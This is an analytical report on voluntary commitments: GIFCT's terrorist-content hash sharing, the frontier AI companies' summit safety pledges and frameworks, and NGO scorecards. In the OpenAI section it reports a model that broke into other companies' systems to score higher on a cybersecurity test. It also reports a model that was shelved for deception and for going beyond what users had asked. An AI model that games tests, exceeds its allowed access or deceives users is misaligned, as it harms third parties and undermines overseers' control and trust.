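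The *Christchurch Call*, as published by the French Foreign Ministry, describes its promises as "collective, voluntary commitments". Companies agreed to work on preventing uploads of terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, report publicly on what they removed and review how their algorithms steer users. Governments agreed to address the causes of extremism and enforce their existing laws while respecting free expression. The Call set no deadlines or penalties. Governments later used much the same format, a joint statement at a summit, for pledges by AI companies.

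A unit of the New Zealand government was still coordinating the Call in 2022. In May 2024 New Zealand and France handed that job to a new non-profit, the Christchurch Call Foundation.

### Who belongs to GIFCT and who runs it

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 to deal with groups such as Islamic State using their services. After the Christchurch attack they turned it into an independent non-profit with its own staff.

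To join the forum, a company must ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in its public rules, handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to respecting human rights. It must also be willing to explore new technical tools and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. Companies must meet these conditions before they get access to the database, whereas the RSPO admits palm oil growers that have not yet certified any plantations. While working towards membership in 2024, four platforms published their first transparency reports and two improved their rules on terrorist content, according to GIFCT (2025).

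GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. GIFCT's *2025* (2025) puts the total at "nearly 40", so few members can have left. But the count overstates how many independent companies take part, since Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub are all members.

Members contributed $3.2 million to GIFCT in 2024, slightly less than the $3.3 million it spent. Companies at the "leadership" level give more than $750,000 each, and others choose how much to pay. Three leadership-level contributions would make up at least 70% of the $3.2 million.

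The four founders originally held all the board seats. In August 2024 The Sunday Times reported that some members thought the board seat held by X, formerly Twitter, was damaging GIFCT's credibility because of Hamas content on the platform (BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*). By July 2025 the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. GIFCT's annual report gave no reason for the change, and still listed X among the members using the database or preparing to use it.

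Discord and Twitch were elected to GIFCT's board for 2026. GIFCT says this carries out a recommendation from a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR, which GIFCT published in 2021. But according to Ofcom, the assessment also recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with groups outside the industry within two years. Five years later, companies hold every board seat. Civil society groups and six governments, including New Zealand and France, sit on a committee that can only advise the board, according to GIFCT's *Governance*.

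### How the hash database works

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Members can use hashes to recognise an image or video they have seen before, including visually similar copies, without sending one another the original.

1. A member finds a terrorist video on its service and decides that it meets GIFCT's criteria.
2. The member calculates a hash and adds it to the database with a label, such as glorification of terrorist acts.
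3. Other members compare the hash with content on their own services.
4. If one of them finds a match, it decides under its own rules whether to remove the content.

At first the database covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added footage by attackers who film their own violence, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda.

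By the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes. Many of them represent near-identical versions of the same item, so they correspond to about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 documents.

### How an attack triggers the protocol

GIFCT also has an emergency procedure for attacks that are likely to produce online footage. Its highest level, the Content Incident Protocol, applies when four conditions hold:

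- A terrorist or mass violence attack is under way.
- The attacker or an accomplice has livestreamed or recorded it.
- The video shows murder or attempted murder.
- The video is on a member's platform, or has spread so widely that it will inevitably reach one.

A middle level covers photographs, audio and text. At the middle and top levels, GIFCT alerts its members and lets them add hashes of the attacker's material to the database. At the lowest level, they only share information.

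GIFCT activated the procedure 21 times between 2019 and the end of 2024, including eight times at the highest level. It did so another 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025, so the increase may reflect new rules as well as more attacks.

### The Buffalo attack, 14 May 2022

The protocol's best-documented test came when a gunman who admired the Christchurch attacker killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ofcom's review and the notice GIFCT (2022) published at the time make a fairly exact timeline possible.

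| Time in Buffalo | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 30 minutes before the attack | The gunman invited people to a private Discord server containing his diary, and 15 followed the link. |
| Within two minutes of the first violence | Twitch cut off his livestream, which had had at most 28 viewers. |
| 14 May, 4:52 pm, about two hours after the attack | GIFCT activated the protocol. |
| 15 May, 6:31 pm | GIFCT ended the protocol. Members had added hashes for about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos. |
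| 19 May | Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms. |

Twitch acted quickly, but somebody had already recorded the stream. Meta's systems detected and removed about a million pieces of content related to the shooting from Facebook and Instagram, according to a BuzzFeed News report on an investigation by New York's attorney general. But three days after the attack, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a copy on Twitter with almost 460,000 views (*Videos of the Buffalo mass shooting remain online*, 2022). After five days, the Anti-Defamation League could still find footage on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit, and on less strictly moderated services such as Gab, HSToday reported.

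Links caused much of the trouble because a database of image and video hashes could not recognise them. Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mostly shared links to videos hosted elsewhere. One link was shared more than 12,000 times on Facebook before the company removed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Internet trolls should not dictate the terms of public exposure to hate*. The year before the attack, GIFCT had announced that it would add links and PDF manifestos to the database, but neither was ready in time (GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022)). GIFCT's breakdown of the database at the end of 2024 includes PDFs but no links.

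Some of the sites carrying the footage also had no access to the hashes because they were not members. The video host Streamable joined only in 2024, and TikTok in 2025.

### Did the protocol limit the spread?

The number of hashes is a poor measure of the protocol's success. After a 2020 shooting in Glendale, Arizona, members added 198 distinct videos (GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020)), more than they did after Buffalo. GIFCT notes that these counts measure how many versions people made, not how often anyone uploaded or watched them.

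Some of the experts Ofcom interviewed thought the database and protocol had significantly reduced the spread of terrorist images and videos on members' platforms since Christchurch. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who advises the Counter Extremism Project, disagreed. He said companies had largely failed to stop people re-uploading the Buffalo video, "despite years of promises from the tech industry" (Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*).

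Both views could be right, since companies can block most copies and still leave enough online for millions of people to see. Nobody has a good estimate of how far the video would have spread without the protocol.

Ofcom compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis, Tennessee, that September, part of which the gunman streamed on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the protocol both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom concluded that industry responses seemed to have played very little role in how far the footage spread, and that a small, dedicated group of ideological followers could make a large difference. Because both attacks triggered the protocol, the comparison cannot show that it had no effect. But footage is much harder to contain when an attack has an eager audience, so GIFCT's success with one video may not carry over to the next.

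Ofcom relied mostly on interviews and information that companies volunteered, whereas Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has been able to demand answers. In March 2024 it sent legal notices to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit, asking what they were doing about terrorist material. It reported some good practice but also shortfalls in detecting and removing the material. Four of these services belonged to GIFCT or had a parent company that did, so membership does not guarantee that a company's own systems work well.

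### Errors that outsiders cannot find

GIFCT's report for 2024 contains no error rate for the database. Members can record whether they agree with a hash and its label. By the end of that year they had done so for only about 2% of hashes, and they nearly always agreed. Since members choose which hashes to comment on, their agreement is weak evidence about the other 98%.

An outside auditor would struggle to do better, because only members can use the database and GIFCT does not hold the original images and videos. The company that added a hash may have deleted the original to comply with privacy law, and it is extremely difficult to reconstruct the original from the hash. An audit would therefore require members to keep a sample of originals for inspection.

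Ofcom notes that one wrong entry can lead several platforms to remove the same lawful image. Some entries also require difficult judgements. Of the hashes labelled by type of content, 76% carry the label for glorifying terrorist acts, but a propaganda channel and a news programme might use the same picture, with the same hash, for opposite purposes.

GIFCT replies that a match never triggers automatic removal on another member's platform. This is a safeguard where a company has moderators to look at the context, but a small company may find it easier to remove every match. In 2024 START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a review for GIFCT that recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The review examined the criteria for adding content and how members used the database, which is useful but does not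 replace checking a sample of the entries.

The Call also faces a constitutional objection in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what the government can ban but not what a private company can remove. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes persistent calls for platforms to censor terrorism-related speech that the government could not. The Call asks companies to respect free expression, but a user whose lawful post is removed may have no constitutional claim against the platform.

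### Lost evidence and missing platforms

An armed group's propaganda video can also be evidence of a war crime. If platforms block it at upload or delete it everywhere, investigators may never see it. A restricted archive could preserve such footage without leaving it in public view, but GIFCT could not run one as it now operates because it stores no source material.

GIFCT told Ofcom that any company can join if it is willing and meets the criteria, and it now has staff who help applicants. But a small platform with a handful of employees may not be able to produce transparency reports, and a site that welcomes extremists has no reason to try. Looser criteria would bring in more sites but would also give the hashes to companies with weaker safeguards.

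Tech Against Terrorism fills part of the gap by collecting the addresses of pages with terrorist content and alerting more than 100 platforms, including platforms outside its own scheme. Each platform still decides whether to remove the content.

### Why this pledge was easier to keep

Much terrorist propaganda was illegal, and most large platforms already banned it. They had little to lose commercially by deleting a video of a massacre. Brookings' *Dual use regulation* describes terrorism as a severe but relatively rare harm online, and misinformation as often more common and less severe. The disinformation code has been harder to sustain partly because platforms have to handle far more content, with much less agreement about what to remove.

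Sharing hashes is also cheap. GIFCT spent $183,753 directly on the database and incident response in 2024, not counting what members spend on their own systems and moderators. Each new hash can help every other member, so a company benefits from taking part. The benefits of checking other companies' hashes are less obvious, which may be one reason so few hashes have any feedback.

The practical promises were also modest compared with the Call's aim of eliminating terrorist content online. A company could share hashes, answer an alert and publish a report while copies of an attack video stayed on its service. The companies have largely done what GIFCT asks, but have not achieved the Call's aim.

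Governments also added legal pressure. The European Commission proposed a law on terrorist content in September 2018, so companies that signed the Call the next year knew that regulation might follow. The resulting regulation has applied since 7 June 2022, about three weeks after the Buffalo attack. An authority in any member state can order a service that hosts users' content to remove terrorist material within one hour. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

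The regulation covers services operating in the EU whether or not they belong to GIFCT, so it reaches some small platforms that the voluntary scheme has missed. It exempts material published for journalism, research, education or art, and requires companies to preserve what they remove for six months. The preserved material helps with appeals and terrorism cases, but war crimes investigations often begin much later.

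Hash sharing is still useful under the one-hour rule because it can catch copies that nobody has reported. The hour starts only when a company receives an order about particular content, which an authority first has to find. But the law makes it harder to tell how much of the companies' recent effort is voluntary. Even before Buffalo, British law required Twitch and TikTok to protect users from terrorist material, and Ofcom examined both companies' responses before deciding not to open formal investigations. GIFCT used its protocol after the October 2019 synagogue attack in Halle, Germany, before either the British or the EU rules applied. The companies therefore built the system voluntarily, though they had good reason to expect that governments would act if they did not.

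## Frontier AI companies' summit commitments

Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI have made safety promises to the White House and at international summits. They made the most demanding ones at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies agreed to set a limit on acceptable risk and not to build or release a model that exceeded it. Twelve of the 20 signatories have published the safety frameworks they promised there. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work for safety reasons that year. Laws in the United States and the EU now cover much of what the frameworks contain, but companies still largely decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

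### What companies promised at each summit

The summit pledges built on eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run a copy of it.

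The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and companies used it mainly to describe their safety policies. OpenAI (2023) published an update on its White House commitments and outlined the Preparedness Framework it was developing to deal with severe risks.

| Summit | What companies promised | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To explain their safety policies and work with governments on testing | None |
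| Seoul, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy models that pose intolerable risks | Each company sets its own |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing comparable, but the summit was the deadline for the Seoul frameworks | None added |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To share data on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in many languages | None |

The two New Delhi commitments could help governments track AI's effect on jobs and make models work better for people who don't speak English, but neither limits how dangerous a released model can be.

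Twenty-seven countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government, but companies still set their own. The day after the safety commitments, technology companies issued a second, more general statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which affirmed the values of safety, innovation and inclusivity.

### The Seoul clauses

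The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered clauses. In the text released by the UK government, companies agree to:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they chose them.
3. Explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
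5. Keep improving their methods for assessing and reducing risk.
6. Assign people and resources to carrying out the commitments.
7. Report publicly on how they are doing so.
8. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks and the company's compliance.

The companies had less than nine months to publish a framework covering all this. A separate paragraph repeats the eight White House commitments almost point for point.

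As written, this pledge was stronger than the Consumer Goods Forum's resolution on deforestation, which asked members only to help achieve a goal. The Seoul text has a deadline and a rule for when to stop, and it says "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But like the Forum's resolution, it provides for no monitoring or penalty.

It also gives companies considerable discretion. They choose the thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them. They can withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies explain the changes publicly.

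### Which companies published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024. The UK government added four more on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and the total is now 20. The new signatories were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published its final version that August.

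Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung only a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks, so eight companies had missed the deadline and still had not published one. The latest known count, by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was still 12 companies with frameworks in March 2026.

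Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for these companies. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but no government or fellow signatory is known to have penalised it for having no framework. Some important developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed the pledge.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies as they stood in December 2025. Its categories match the first six Seoul clauses fairly well.

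| Seoul clause | What METR looked for | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks | Rules on when and how often to test | 9 |
| 1. Assess risks | Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| 2. Define intolerable risk | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| 3. Reduce risks | Protection of model weights | 11 |
| 3. Reduce risks | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
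| 4. Stop if necessary | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| 4. Stop if necessary | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| 5. Keep improving | A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| 6. Assign responsibility | Internal or external oversight | 12 |

Companies were most likely to include the promises that restricted them least. All 12 frameworks have a process for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Those eight come from 40% of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

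The fourth clause covers both development and deployment, but only six companies set conditions for halting both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI set them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. Two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, leaving five companies with conditions for both.

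METR recorded whether a framework contained each element, but not how firmly the company had worded it, so a company that says it "may" delay a model can appear in the same row as one that says it will.

### How firm the promises are

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Each framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

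| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades. But a framework that adopted the best practice already found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

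The frameworks scored lowest on the commitments that the Seoul text had set out most specifically. Every company scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. Most frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. SaferAI also found no process in nine of the 12 frameworks for discovering kinds of risk that the company had not already listed.

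These grades apply to documents, so a company's score depends on how detailed its framework is, not on how careful the company is. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

xAI's practice fell short even of its own document. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for cyber capabilities that xAI had set in its February draft. When the final framework came out in August, those thresholds were gone, along with a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards.

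Google DeepMind also loosened its wording. One version of its framework used a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also let the company consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already posed. Several frameworks contain similar comparisons, so when one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

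### What became of the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 52%.

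Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study scored public disclosure, so a company with excellent security scored zero if it had not described it publicly. The scores therefore do not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Some have good reason to withhold details that could help a thief, and others on the list build few models of their own. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did.

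High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would probably have advertised that without a pledge.

The study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the gap reflects self-selection, which also made certified palm oil plantations hard to compare with others.

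### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy did change the company's behavior. To meet the policy's rules on chemical and biological weapons, the company built increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.

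It did not expect the same of the next set of safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer promises a pause, and gave three main reasons.

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
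- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

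An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

| | Old policy (version 2.2) | New policy (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic would pause | No promise to pause |
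| Security against theft by foreign states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI able to do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must make the case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Plans for more capable models | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

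Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists commitments about competitors, including a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic's old promise to pause had been weaker than many people thought. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 it added a footnote widening that exception to cases where a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise had been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, note that the company had let people believe it was binding.

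They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators, while admitting a high risk in a report and justifying the decision to go ahead will draw less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weakened commitment but not the new reports. If no company can bear the consequences of acting alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation.

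On balance, though, Williams and Freund prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in such promises from AI companies.

It is debatable whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. The fourth clause still commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. But the commitment also lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. It has revised the policy four more times since, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

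AI companies face a different problem from palm oil traders or banks. A company that stops buying from cleared land at least keeps its own supply clean, whatever others do. If one AI company pauses and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model may be built almost as soon, and the company that paused loses money and influence. This makes Anthropic's reasoning plausible, but any company that just didn't want to fall behind would give the same reasoning.

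### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It was tightening the controls on its research systems and rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*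 (2026).

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to test it further. The model came out on 3 September as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reaching the highest threshold delayed the model's release but did not prevent it, which the framework allows if OpenAI judges its safeguards to be good enough.

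On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the clearest case so far of a frontier company giving up a planned product for safety reasons, but the published thresholds do not seem to have forced the decision. The version of the framework that METR examined tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but not deception. OpenAI apparently applied an internal standard that it had not promised to meet, so outsiders could not have accused it of breaking its framework if it had released the model. It also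 had a commercial reason for caution, since customers have little reason to use an assistant that deceives them.

### Are occasional delays enough?

Anthropic also slowed down after dropping its promise to do so. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the delay.

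Critics had already objected to this kind of decision. When the companies slowed some of their work in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdown a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also said companies should use the extra time to build serious controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

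That estimate is about the whole industry, so it supports Anthropic's point that one company can achieve little by slowing down alone. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer.

Some people inside the companies want a joint slowdown. Employees of several signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination. OpenAI says it will develop voluntary standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". It also wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop, a decision the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to make for themselves.

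### Which promises are now law

Lawmakers have made parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its own framework can therefore be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

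New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
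| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A code of practice explains how companies can meet the EU's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The code most closely resembles the second and fourth clauses of the Seoul commitments. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

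These laws make it harder for a company to have no framework, or to publish one and ignore it, but they do less to prevent it from writing an undemanding one. California requires developers to describe their thresholds but does not say how high they may be. Companies also define the levels themselves under the EU code, although the Commission can challenge their judgement.

Companies have also started to separate legal requirements from voluntary commitments. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May with a Frontier Governance Framework covering the Californian law and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the older Preparedness Framework still governs practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that it may define catastrophic risk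 differently.

A company that keeps its voluntary promises separate from its legal compliance document can promise more than the law requires without risking a fine for every shortfall. Platforms facing the same risk withdrew many of their promises when the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight. But regulators will probably enforce only the compliance document, so the more ambitious promises remain as easy to change as before. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect.

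### The Paris Call of November 2026

Companies have kept making voluntary promises alongside these laws. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with six countries, including France and Canada. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

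The alerts could be useful after a summer in which one company's model broke into another's systems. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so it is weaker than the commitments the companies made at Seoul two and a half years earlier. Google and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, did not join, and neither did the governments of the United States and China.

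## Whether NGO scorecards make companies deliver

No official body checks most voluntary pledges, so NGOs often do it by grading companies in public. Their scorecards make it easier to see which companies made a pledge and later dropped it. It is much less certain that they make companies keep their pledges. The best-known study found that companies with poor environmental ratings improved more than others, but those ratings were for investors. No comparable study is known for the main scorecards on forests, online platforms or AI.

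### How raters arrive at a score

A rater chooses indicators, looks for evidence on each, awards points and combines them using weights. Forest 500, a yearly rating by the environmental non-profit Global Canopy, covers the 500 companies with the most influence over trade in nine commodities linked to deforestation. In Forest 500's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026), commitments make up 25% of a company's score. The other 75% depends on how the company carries out its commitments, reports on them and has them verified. The raters look only at what companies publish on their own websites. In 2023 they began letting each company comment on its assessment before publication, according to Global Canopy's *A decade of deforestation data* (2024).

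The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a formula. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, so an expert could mark a company down heavily for one serious failing. But outsiders cannot recalculate the result, because the individual grades are confidential.

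### How a bad score might change a company

Public embarrassment is the most obvious way scorecards could make companies deliver, though raters don't always describe it as their aim. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said of its first index in 2024 that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A company may also want to outrank a particular competitor. Investors can use scores to choose shares, and employees who want stricter safety rules can show their managers that a rival did better.

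Investors have so far put little pressure on companies over deforestation. Global Canopy also rated 150 financial institutions, and 55% of them had no deforestation policy in 2023. BlackRock, Vanguard and Wells Fargo had gone ten years without publishing one. Investors without a policy of their own are unlikely to punish a food company for lacking one.

Press coverage can influence companies more than a grade does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that only one of the companies it rated, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company.

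### What happened after poor environmental ratings

A company that improves after a bad score might have improved anyway. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, partly addressed this by studying several hundred companies while an environmental rating agency was expanding its coverage. The expansion added companies that had not asked to be rated, so the results were less likely to reflect companies that sought a rating because they already planned to improve.

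Companies with low ratings later improved more than companies with high ratings. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Cheap improvements also make the result harder to interpret, because dirty factories may have easier cuts left to make and so might have improved more even without ratings.

Rowley, Shipilov and Greve report in *Board reform versus profits* that other research on rankings has produced mixed results. They studied ratings of how companies run their boards and argue that managers give public ratings a lower priority than profit goals. If so, a scorecard should work best on things that cost little, such as publishing a policy, and less well on tracing beef through several layers of suppliers, which costs far more. There is also some evidence that companies respond more to a rating when more of their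 competitors are rated.

### Forest scores

Forest 500's latest figures, for 2025, show how much easier it is to make a commitment than to report results. The right-hand column gives the share of companies reporting that more than half their volume was free of deforestation and other conversion of natural land.

| Commodity | Companies with a deforestation commitment | Companies reporting that over half their volume is deforestation- and conversion-free |
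|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 76% | 40% |
| Timber | 75% | 14% |
| Cocoa | 56% | 9% |
| Pulp and paper | 54% | 13% |
| Soy | 48% | 7% |
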